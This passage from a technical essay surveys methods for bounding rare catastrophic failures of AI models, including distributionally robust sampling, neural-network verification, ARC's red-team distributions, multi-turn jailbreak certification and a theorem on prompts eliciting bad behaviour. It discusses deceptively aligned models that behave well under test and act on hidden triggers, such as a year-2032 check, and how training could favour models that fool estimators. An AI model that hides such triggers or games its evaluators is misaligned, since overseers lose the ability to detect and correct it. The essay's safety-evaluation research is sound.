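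Attack experiments give information in only one direction. An attack that succeeds with eight changes proves that the distance is at most eight, which can raise a lower bound on R(U). A failed attack proves nothing about the distance, because a better search might have succeeded. An upper bound requires a proof that no short attack exists. If the developer could prove that all but a share s of prompts are at least k changes from A, then setting λ = 1/k in the formula would give

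R(U) ≤ δ/k + s.

With such proofs, ordinary sampling would become useful again, because a developer could estimate how the distances are distributed from a few thousand typical prompts without ever observing a catastrophe. The proofs are the difficult part. For the passphrase model, proving that a prompt is 20 changes away from a catastrophe amounts to showing that no slot string with fewer than 20 changes works. For a model of unknown construction, the search would also have to cover changes to the text and the number.

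### How slowly the worst case falls

The computation is much easier if the dangerous set is known and has a simple shape. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the nominal distribution is a standard normal in n dimensions and that the dangerous set is closed and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The distance from the mean to the nearest point of the set is r. The family contains every distribution that can be reached by moving the nominal distribution's probability mass an average squared distance of at most δ².

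As r grows, the worst-case probability is provably at least about δ²/r², because each unit of probability moved from near the centre to the target uses r² of the δ² budget. The nominal probability falls much faster, roughly like e^(−r²/2). For δ = 0.001 and r = 10, the nominal probability is below 10⁻²³, but the worst case is at least 10⁻⁸. Once the event is far out, making it rarer under P therefore does little to lower the worst case.

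Their algorithm, Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling (DRIS), first finds the distance u at which moving every point within u of the target into it would exactly use up the budget. It then estimates the nominal probability of lying within u of the target. Both steps involve rare events, so DRIS draws samples near the edge of this enlarged set. In the direction of the target, it adds a scaled exponential random number to the distance r − u. It draws the other coordinates from their usual normal distribution and weights every sample to correct for the shift. It reuses the same random draws for every trial value of u, so the search needs no extra samples. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a fixed large sample, the relative error shrinks toward zero as the event becomes rarer, an unusually strong guarantee for rare-event simulation.

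They tested DRIS with ten million samples per estimate. The first target was a wedge in two dimensions, with δ = 0.001. At r = 5, DRIS estimated the worst-case probability as 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ with a 95% relative error of 0.04%, compared with about 20% for plain sampling. Its variance was about 221,000 times lower, but it took nine times as long to run, so it was about 25,000 times as efficient overall. Exponential twisting, an established importance-sampling method, had a relative error of 0.07%. By our calculation, the nominal probability of the wedge at r = 5 is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the worst case is about 360 times as large. At r = 2, it is only 1.8 times as large. In the second test, they estimated the chance of a large loss on a portfolio of options on five assets. For the rarest loss, DRIS was about 30,000 times as efficient as plain sampling.

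These experiments show that a worst case over a transport family can be computed accurately for very rare events. The results don't carry over to a neural network, because DRIS has to compute the distance from each sample to the target, and a catastrophic set of token strings isn't known in advance. Such a set also isn't convex, and Ahn and colleagues leave nonconvex targets to future work. They have verified their guarantees only for normal nominal distributions.

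Financial risk researchers have studied the same slow decay as a defect. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) considers the average loss in the worst share β of cases. If the transport family limits the average distance moved to δ, a worst distribution shifts only these cases, moving them outward by δ/β. In Deo's illustration δ is 0.1 and β is 0.001, so the shift is 100. We calculate that the loss reached or exceeded once in 1,000 cases under the original distribution is about 3.6 for the light-tailed example and 27 for the heavy-tailed one. The shift is therefore larger, relative to the original losses, for the light-tailed distribution, which seemed safer. A chi-square ball raises the light-tailed risk by a factor that approaches only about 1.6 as β shrinks.

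To address this, Deo uses a divergence ball that excludes distributions with heavier tails than its centre, and extrapolates that centre from moderately rare data. The worst case over this ball grows at the same rate as the true risk. This avoids overly cautious estimates of insurance claims or fire losses, but the ball, like the Kullback–Leibler ball, leaves out triggers that were never sampled.

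*Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Scalable Framework to Characterize Extreme Value Distributions* (Kuiper, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the transport cost but lets the adversary choose only distributions with the form that extreme value theory predicts for the maxima of large samples. Without this restriction, the worst case would be too pessimistic. No comparable theory exists for narrowing the family when attackers write the prompts.

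### Families with a fixed mean and covariance

A moment family contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, so defining one requires only those averages and no nominal distribution. The inputs must be vectors of real numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel values, though tokens can be encoded that way.

Consider a single number Z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that a catastrophe occurs when Z is at least d. For any t > 0, the square of (Z + t)/(d + t) is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ d and never negative, so the catastrophe probability is at most its average, (1 + t²)/(d + t)². The best choice is t = 1/d, which gives

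R(U) ≤ 1/(1 + d²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The distribution that puts probability 1/(1 + d²) on d and the rest on −1/d has mean 0 and variance 1, and it attains the bound.

The bound extends to a closed convex set in any number of dimensions, with d as the distance from the mean to the set in standard deviations. A flat boundary through the set's nearest point to the mean puts the whole set in a half-space that excludes the mean, and the one-dimensional argument applies to that half-space. The probability outside the set can be arranged to give the required mean and covariance, so the bound is exact.

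The moment family's worst case falls to one in a million only when d² = 999,999, which is about 1,000 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, 4.75 standard deviations would be enough, but at that distance the moment family's worst case is about 4%. The results of Ahn and colleagues show the same kind of decay, because in both cases a limit on average squared distance still permits a small probability very far away.

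In the passphrase example, we can represent each slot token by 50,000 indicators, one per vocabulary item, that equal 1 for the token present and 0 for the others. The indicator for a particular token at a particular position has mean 1/50,000, so a value of 1 is about 224 standard deviations above the mean. Over twenty independent positions, the passphrase is 224 × √20 ≈ 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, and the bound is about 10⁻⁶. The true worst case is lower because the covariance fixes how often two given tokens appear together. The whole passphrase can't appear more often than its first two tokens do, which is (1/50,000)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the time.

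The passphrase model therefore passes, but only because the family excludes the attack. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the passphrase, each passphrase token would appear at its position about 51 times as often as under P, and the mean would no longer match. Fixing the averages to values measured before deployment assumes that attackers will preserve them, but they don't have to. The family reaches inputs that P never produces, but only at rates too low to disturb the averages.

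### Verification with semidefinite programming

Moment families have the practical advantage of combining well with methods for proving properties of neural networks. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) choose an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε, then try to prove that the network gives a safe output for every input in the ellipsoid. If the proof succeeds, only inputs outside the ellipsoid can produce an unsafe output, so the probability of an unsafe output is at most ε under every distribution in the family.

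The second step handles the network's activation functions. A common one, ReLU, outputs y = max(0, x), which the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy describe exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues weight such conditions for all the neurons and combine them with the descriptions of the ellipsoid and the safe region into a single condition on a matrix. They then search for weights that satisfy this condition by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that requires certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues or no positive ones. Finding such weights completes the proof. If the search fails, the network may still be safe, because the combined condition is stricter than necessary.

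The first step uses the multidimensional Chebyshev inequality. For n inputs, the ellipsoid must extend √(n/ε) standard deviations from the mean. With two inputs and ε = 0.05, that is 6.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 if the inputs are known to be normal. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the figures are 1,414 and 5.3. Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method with normal inputs and a 95% ellipsoid, so they avoided the larger ellipsoids that the moment family needs. Their networks had two inputs, two outputs and 10, 30 or 50 hidden neurons.

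*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends this method to account for how severe failures are. It uses a loss that is positive when the network's output is unsafe. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases, and Kishida requires it to be at most zero for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. This also keeps the probability of failure at or below ε, because otherwise every loss in the worst fraction ε would be positive, and so would their average. The requirement is still a semidefinite condition, and the sets of allowed inputs need not be ellipsoids. When they are ellipsoids with the shape of the covariance, Kishida proves that the result is the same as that of Fazlyab and colleagues.

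The first experiment verified a controller with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The new method and the earlier one produced the same safe ellipsoids at each of the risk levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Some samples from the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution fell outside these ellipsoids, as a probabilistic guarantee allows.

The second experiment uses a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and ten outputs. It is 98% accurate on test images. Kishida set ε to 0.2 and drew inputs from six distributions that share the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. For each input, the margin is the network's score for 6 minus its highest score for any other digit, so a negative margin means the network misclassified the input.

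| Input distribution | Share classified as 6 | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

The six distributions have the same first two moments, yet their error rates range from zero to 5.7%, which supports verifying against the whole family. The negative value for Student's t seems to conflict with the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for every member, possibly because the formal requirement compares 6 with each of the other digits separately, while the table uses whichever digit scores highest for each input. Kishida describes the result as a tail failure and doesn't reconcile it with the guarantee.

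A risk level of 0.2 is 200,000 times the tolerance in our examples, ε = 10⁻⁶. At that tolerance, the ellipsoid for 64 inputs would extend √(64/10⁻⁶) = 8,000 standard deviations from the mean, and the network would have to classify everything inside it as a 6. Most of that region contains no possible image, but the family fixes only the mean and covariance, so distributions in the family can still put probability there.

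The matrix condition is also hard to scale to large networks. Its matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more, or 97 rows for the digit classifier. A network with a million neurons would need a matrix with about 10¹² entries, and the number of weights to optimize can also grow with the square of the number of neurons.

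## Distributions constructed by a red team

A developer can also build the family by asking a red team to describe input distributions on which the model might fail, rather than using a mathematical rule or a list of attackers. The developer then takes the highest estimated catastrophe probability among these distributions. The team only needs to describe a process with some chance of producing a catastrophic input, not find the input itself. This lets the method account for more hidden triggers, but the result depends on which distributions the team thinks of and how accurate the estimates are.

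### From finding inputs to describing a process

In adversarial training, a red team searches for catastrophic inputs and the developer trains the model until those inputs are harmless. ARC describes several ways this can fail. Users may try inputs the team never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the team had, and a model may behave well whenever it detects signs of training.

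ARC's alternative treats a red team's procedure as a source of random inputs. For instance, the team might have another AI system rewrite training prompts or write attacks from scratch. The procedure turns random numbers into prompts, so it defines a distribution D, and each attempt succeeds with probability D(A). A million failed attempts show only that D(A) is probably below three in a million. With an estimator that could distinguish 10⁻¹² from zero, the team could learn much more from the same procedure.

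There is some reason to expect a deceptively aligned model to have a positive D(A), since even one that is very good at recognizing tests will probably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally. If it does so on one test prompt in a trillion, D(A) is 10⁻¹², and a team that runs a billion prompts has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. ARC expects a benign model's D(A) to be far lower.

The advantage disappears if D is only a list of prompts. Running the model on the whole list gives D(A) exactly, but D(A) is positive only if the list contains a catastrophic input. The team therefore has to describe many more prompts than anyone can run.

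### Training against the worst distribution

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, A_θ for its catastrophic set, and U for the distributions that the red team can describe. The training problem is

min over θ of [ max over D in U of D(A_θ) ],

combined with an ordinary training loss that keeps the model useful. The red team looks for a distribution with a high catastrophe probability, the developer changes θ to lower it, and the two steps repeat.

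If each distribution in U puts all its weight on a single input, D(A_θ) is 1 when that input is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and the problem is ordinary adversarial training. If U already contains such a distribution for every input, adding wider distributions can't raise the exact maximum, because D(A_θ) for a wider distribution is an average of these zeros and ones. Wider distributions therefore wouldn't help a red team that could search all inputs perfectly, but they help a real team, which can describe a distribution that includes a catastrophic input without knowing which input that is.

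The choice of estimator also affects whether training benefits. Wu and Hilton point out that training to lower an importance-sampling estimate is a form of adversarial training, since it involves finding failures and training on them. If the sampler finds no failures, the estimate is zero and training can't lower it. An estimator that works from activations can return a positive value even when no failure has been found, and gradient descent can reduce that value if it is a differentiable function of the parameters. The developer would probably train on the logarithm of the estimate, since a change from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ would be negligible next to an ordinary loss.

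The red team's descriptions need some restriction. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input and takes two requirements from Christiano. It should remain reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it should be easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a bad model. The red team may therefore describe an input as one that contains X, but not only as one that would make the model want to kill all humans, because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to test for. In our notation, it specifies a distribution conditioned on A. If such distributions were allowed, every model with a catastrophic input would have a worst case of 1, as it does over the family of all distributions.

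The post argues for weighting described situations rather than applying a strict rule. Each situation's weight is the chance that it will arise in deployment multiplied by the chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does, so far-fetched descriptions count for little. This requires a good forecast of deployment, and the post's proposed overseer is a strengthened version of the model being trained. The post raises the concern that teaching this system how deployment differs from training could also help it choose when to defect.

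### Choosing a Gaussian

ARC's simplest example uses normal (Gaussian) distributions over inputs that are vectors of numbers. The red team chooses a mean μ₀ and a covariance matrix Σ₀ to maximize the estimated catastrophe probability. At each layer of the network, the estimator calculates the mean and covariance of the output, replaces the true output distribution with a normal one that matches them, and passes that to the next layer. The last layer, which includes the catastrophe detector, yields the estimate. The developer then trains the model to lower this estimate on the chosen distribution.

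A one-dimensional example shows how a red team can use distributions to search for a catastrophic input. Suppose a model fails whenever its input is at least 6, and the team begins with a standard normal distribution. The failure probability is about 10⁻⁹, so a million samples would almost certainly contain no failure. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 raises the probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 290 times as high, so the team can tell that it is moving in the right direction. If the team continues until the mean is above 6 and then shrinks the variance, the probability approaches 1 and the team has found a catastrophic input. Wide distributions are most useful when the search stalls before that point.

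The normal approximation can be badly wrong in the tails. If a standard normal number passes through a single ReLU, the output has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584. The true probability that it reaches 5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For the matching normal distribution, 5 is (5 − 0.399)/0.584 ≈ 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 180 million times too low. Matching the mean and covariance minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, but that divergence is an average, so rare events barely affect it. ARC lists finding a measure more sensitive to catastrophe as an open problem.

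### A model that waits for 2032

In a 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. Until then it behaves as its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not trigger the different behavior, because a capable model would detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

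A red team can't know who will be president in 2032, but it can randomize the name, along with any other details it cannot fake convincingly. Most of the resulting articles will fail the model's checks, but with enough randomization, a few should pass. Hilton imagines an estimator that finds three neurons in the model, one checking the president's name and the others checking other details. The estimator can determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, even without an article that makes them do so.

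We can put numbers on the example. Suppose the team draws the president's name from 10,000 candidates and two other details from 1,000 candidates each, all independently, and the model accepts only one value of each. In a million articles, the name neuron fires about 100 times and each of the others about 1,000 times. The estimator multiplies the three rates:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Plain sampling would need about 30 billion articles for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

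Multiplying the neurons' firing rates is safer here than on real prompts, where the relevant properties may be correlated in ways that nobody can determine from the model. The team drew the details independently, so it knows they are uncorrelated. The neurons may still be correlated if two of them respond to the same detail. If the second neuron also responded to the president's name, both would fire on the same 1 in 10,000 articles. The true probability would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, but multiplying the three rates would give 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹¹, which is 10,000 times too low.

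The model should fail the test, even though its estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ is far below our tolerance of one in a million. Every real article from 2032 will contain the right combination of details, while the team's distribution produces it once in 10¹⁰ articles, so the density ratio is at least 10¹⁰. To cover the real articles, the developer has to divide the tolerance by this ratio, as with an equal-weight mixture of attackers, and require an estimate below 10⁻⁶/10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶. The model's estimate exceeds that limit by a factor of a million.

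Hilton hopes that once an algorithm has found the branch for 2032, removing it will not be too difficult. But training can also lower the estimate by making the trigger stricter. If the model learns a fourth check that one article in 1,000 satisfies, the estimate falls to 10⁻¹³, and the model still misbehaves in 2032. The developer will notice if the team randomized that fourth detail among 1,000 values, because the density ratio is then 10¹³ and the limit is 10⁻¹⁹. If instead the team got the detail wrong in every article, D(A) is zero and the model passes.

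A listener at the talk asked why, if distribution shift is the main concern, the catastrophe probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of a more adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same problem, since someone has to come up with plausible situations in which the model might misbehave before the developer has something to train against. He wasn't sure that this was a very good answer. It does show that distributions are no worse than single inputs in this respect. The 2032 example suggests that they can be better, because the team can leave blanks for what it doesn't know, though it may leave them in the wrong places.

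ARC acknowledges the same limit. If a deceptive model expects to see a particular input that the team doesn't know about or can't synthesize, such as a factor of RSA-2048, the test will miss that input. ARC hopes to fix this by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system", so that the estimate also includes anything the model knows about its future inputs.

### Objections to constructed distributions

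In his essay *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi says a developer might treat such estimates as real probabilities of catastrophe or simply as numbers to reduce in training. He finds the training use promising because it could improve adversarial training even if the numbers had no exact meaning, and he especially favors experiments with far simpler tools than ARC has in mind. He doubts that the more ambitious version will work.

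He doubts that anyone can describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic. In the 2032 example, though, one convincing article in 10¹⁰ is enough. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to produce the inputs, so that the team wouldn't have to write the distribution by hand, but this would make the density ratio larger. Suppose that real articles from 2032 are, on average, 0.1 bits per token less likely under the generator than under their true distribution. Over 1,000 tokens the typical density ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the estimate would have to be below about 10⁻³⁶, whereas Wu and Hilton's experiments stopped at 10⁻⁹.

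Matolcsi thinks it is even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on a certain type of distribution when no one can identify a specific input on which it would. But the prediction can be fairly coarse. A team that suspects the model will behave differently in the future doesn't have to guess the year or the checks, because it can randomize the year too and let the estimator look for the checks. It can also estimate the probability for many candidate distributions and investigate those with the highest estimates. These methods don't help with a kind of trigger nobody has thought of. In ARC's example, a model acts on a forecast of the future derived from "arcane sociological principles".

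Training on the estimates can also make them less informative, a problem often called Goodharting. Matolcsi says the estimates would have to be really reliable for training against them to be safe. ARC's account of its layer-by-layer methods gives an example of an error that training could exploit. One layer computes a pseudorandom bit from the input, and the next layer computes the same bit again and checks whether the two agree. They always do, but an estimator that can't detect that the bits are the same treats them as independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at one half. If a model did this with 40 bits and misbehaved whenever all 40 pairs agreed, the estimated probability of misbehaviour would be 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³, while the true probability would be 1. Training that rewards low estimates could favour such a model over a harmless one.

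The red team's search selects for errors in the other direction, because it looks for the highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 distributions have the same true catastrophe probability, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten either way. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 10³·²⁴ ≈ 1,700 times too high. An overestimate wastes training effort but is less dangerous than an underestimate. Existing estimators make both kinds of error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes QLD's overestimates to its assumption that two parts of the activations are independent, since making them uncorrelated doesn't make them independent, and unusually large activations can remain afterward.

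A developer could reduce the danger by using the estimates only to reject models, since rejecting nine candidates out of ten selects for an estimator's errors far less strongly than millions of gradient steps do. The developer could also train against one estimator and test with another, but this helps only if their errors differ, and two methods that both assume independence might fail on the same model. ARC considers its layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed partly for this reason, and hopes to model all the layers together.

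Matolcsi's greatest worry is that the estimation may be impossible. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in so many ways that he sees no hope of adding up their probabilities. ARC's usual reply is that an estimate only has to reflect what the model or its training process "knows" about the risk. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process does. The reply is easiest to defend when the misbehaviour is deliberate, because a branch that checks for 2032 is a definite structure that an algorithm might find. It is weaker for the ChatGPT example, which is an accumulation of accidents, and for the accident model, whose failures might have no common cause.

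### C3LLM and certified conversation risk

If the developer accepts a fixed list of distributions and failures are common, ordinary sampling gives reliable estimates of the failure probability. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a framework that uses such sampling to compute a confidence interval for the probability that a language model gives a catastrophic answer during a randomly generated conversation.

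The conversations come from a graph of queries. Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request they had language models write related but less harmful queries and kept 100. Two queries are joined in the graph if a numerical measure of how similar their meanings are lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbours are related without being near-copies. A conversation consists of five different queries, and the framework generates it in one of four ways:

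- Random node draws the queries without regard to the graph and puts a jailbreak text before each one with probability 0.2.
- Graph path follows edges, so that each query is related to the one before.
- Graph path with a harmful target also requires the last query to be close to the harmful request.
- Adaptive with rejection reacts to the model. After an answer it favours neighbours closer to the harmful request, and after a refusal it favours those further away.

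For each request and each type of conversation, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They then calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability. The upper limit is the probability at which 2.5% of such sets of 50 would contain the observed number of failures or fewer, and the lower limit is the probability at which 2.5% would contain the observed number or more. The method is exact when the conversations are sampled independently, and it assumes nothing about how the model works.

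The table shows the cybercrime results for six models from 2024 and 2025. Each entry gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 requests.

| Model | Random node | Graph path | Path with harmful target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
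| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The intervals clearly separate the safest models from the most dangerous. Nova Premier's median upper limits are at most 10.6%, while DeepSeek-R1's median lower limits are at least 47.2%. Models with similar failure rates are harder to rank because their intervals overlap. On graph path, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 has an interval of 12.3–37.1% and gpt-oss-120b has one of 22.9–50.8%. Random conversations with jailbreak texts are the most dangerous distribution for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large but the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4, which fails more often when the conversation leads gradually toward the harmful request. On the chemical and biological requests, Claude Sonnet 4's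 median interval is 0.1–10.6% under all four distributions, which corresponds to one failure in 50 conversations.

Fixed test sets often gave failure rates below the certified lower limit. For DeepSeek-R1, the limit exceeded the failure rate on single queries by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and distribution. It exceeded the failure rate on a fixed set of five-query conversations by the same margin in 22 combinations.

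The guarantee covers only the distribution that generated the conversations. Even if all 50 are harmless, the upper limit is the p that solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which is 7.1%, or 71,000 times our tolerance. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure. If a developer drew 50 prompts from P for our four example models, each model would almost certainly produce no failures and receive the same interval of 0–7.1%, which is vacuous in both senses.

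More samples would not help against an attacker who uses queries outside the graph. Even within the graph, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ≈ 9 × 10⁹ sequences of five queries. A model that failed on only one of them would almost certainly pass the test, and anyone who knew that sequence could make it fail every time. The adaptive distribution responds to refusals by a fixed rule and doesn't search for the worst conversation. The intervals also don't account for errors in GPT-4o's verdicts, so they bound the rate of harm as judged by GPT-4o.

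A developer who wanted the worst case over all four distributions would take the largest of the four probabilities. Each of the four intervals must be wider for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence. Splitting the allowed error equally among them raises the upper limit for zero failures from 7.1% to 1 − 0.00625^(1/50) ≈ 9.7%. Adding distributions widens the intervals only modestly, which suits a red team that wants to include its own, as long as the failures it looks for are common enough to appear in samples.

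In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced a programming language in which developers can write their own prompt distributions for this kind of test, and used it to reproduce C3LLM's graph-path test. They argue that certification has to be statistical because isolated failures are inevitable in such large input spaces, and that sampling-based certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. This fairly describes current tools for large models, but it also means accepting the limit that ARC wants to overcome, since a sampling-based certificate can't detect a failure too rare to sample.

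*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) comes closer to a worst case. It groups conversations into modes, bounds the worst-case probability of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes, then searches for the worst route through them. This is meant to improve on multiplying one worst-case bound per turn, which gives a guarantee that weakens quickly as turns are added. If each turn is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 99%, multiplying guarantees only 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% over five turns. Meeting our tolerance over five turns by multiplying would require a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per turn, and certifying that by sampling would take about 18 million turns without a failure.

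## The family of all input distributions, and certificates that hold for every prompt

A red team's distributions can miss any trigger the team didn't think of. The family of all input distributions covers every possible trigger, but for a deterministic model its worst case is 1 if even one input is catastrophic. Most language models sample their outputs, so their worst case can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer can also limit what such a model produces on every prompt by checking each output before the user sees it.

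### The worst distribution is a single prompt

Let r(x) be the probability that a model gives a catastrophic output on the prompt x, where the randomness comes from sampling tokens. If prompts follow a distribution Q, the catastrophe probability is the average of r(x) under Q. As with mixtures of named attackers, spreading the weight over several prompts cannot beat putting it all on the worst one, so the worst case over all distributions is

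R(U) = sup { r(x) : x is a prompt }.

For a deterministic model, r(x) is 0 or 1, and finding R(U) is ordinary formal verification. For a model that samples its outputs, R(U) can also distinguish rare failures from frequent ones. Suppose one model fails on its worst prompt once in a billion attempts and another does so half the time. A verifier that looked for any combination of prompt and random seed leading to a catastrophe would reject both. R(U) is 10⁻⁹ for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so only the first meets our tolerance of one in a million. This distinction assumes attackers can't choose the seed, and it weakens if they can retry. An attacker who sends the first model its worst prompt a billion times succeeds with probability 63%.

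*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) puts verification and distributional robustness into one framework. Each problem consists of a network (which may be random), a set of input distributions, and a number ψ calculated from the network's output distribution. The network passes if ψ is at most zero for every input distribution in the set. For our purposes, ψ would be the catastrophe probability minus the tolerance. Worst-case verification is the special case where the set consists of point masses, one for each input in the region of interest. Adding every mixture of those point masses would not change the result when ψ is an average minus a constant, for the reason given above.

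Solving such a problem exactly is intractable in general, so they compute an upper bound. Let X₁, …, X_K be the activations at successive layers and c(X_K) the quantity whose average matters at the output. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K of the activations,

E[c(X_K)] = E[λ₁(X₁)] + Σ E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(Xₖ)] + E[c(X_K) − λ_K(X_K)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The identity holds because the added functions cancel. Replacing each average with the largest value it could take gives an upper bound, and each of these smaller problems involves at most two neighbouring layers. The bound is exact if λₖ is the expected final value of c given the activations at layer k, but calculating that function is as hard as the original problem. In practice, one picks a simple type of function and adjusts it to lower the bound.

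The framework gave much better results than earlier methods on image classifiers, but its guarantees are still weak. In one test, a network was supposed to be less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, under every distribution in a set of noise distributions. The test measured AUC, the probability that the network is more confident on a random familiar image than on a random unfamiliar one. The framework raised the proven lower bound on AUC from 5% to 23%. Guessing gives 50%, so the bound doesn't show that the network does better than chance.

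### Whether some prompt always elicits a rare behaviour

If every language model had a prompt on which it almost always failed, R(U) would be close to 1 for all of them, and the distinctions that sampling allows would be useless. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue for something close to this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They summarise their result as showing that any behaviour a model exhibits with nonzero probability can be triggered by some prompt, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length, but their theorem needs stronger assumptions than nonzero probability.

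They give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component with weight α above zero. They assume two things about it. The expected score of its next sentence must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text came before. It must also stay distinguishable from P₊. In text sampled from P₋, however long, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two components' next-sentence distributions must average more than some fixed β.

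Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. The argument is an application of Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as P₋ are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If s is sampled from P₋, each sentence adds more than β on average to the logarithm of that ratio. The odds therefore overcome even a tiny α after roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences.

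Suppose a catastrophic sentence scores −1 and any other sentence scores +1. The expected score is then 1 − 2r(x), so an expected score near −1 means r(x) is near 1. If γ is −1, the worst-case catastrophe probability over all input distributions is 1 for every model that meets the assumptions, however small α is.

Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for two behaviours in Llama models, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. With ε = 0.1, these estimates put the required prompt length between (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20 ≈ 1 sentence and (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 ≈ 7 sentences. Common defences add little to this length. For example, sampling n responses and keeping the best one adds only (ln n)/β sentences, or about a third of a sentence for n = 1,000 and β = 20.

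They also built such prompts. Nobody knows how to extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and sampled prompts from the copy. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the number they had estimated. An initial instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times smaller for a model without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to trigger.

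The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about the ill-behaved component. Consider a model that ignores its context and makes each sentence catastrophic with probability 10⁻⁹, independently of all the others. Its r(x) is 10⁻⁹ on every prompt, so no prompt can make the behaviour more likely, even though its probability is nonzero. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no persistent ill-behaved component. The model produces n catastrophic sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁹ⁿ, so a component that produced only catastrophic sentences could have a weight of at most 10⁻⁹ⁿ, and no positive α satisfies that bound for every n.

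The assumption is plausible for the behaviours in the experiment, because real language models respond to context and their training data contains plenty of disagreeable text. It is much less certain for a catastrophic plan that appears nowhere in the training data. The theorem also covers only a model whose weights are fixed and whose outputs reach the user with no check other than the choice among n responses.

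### Estimating the failure probability of one prompt

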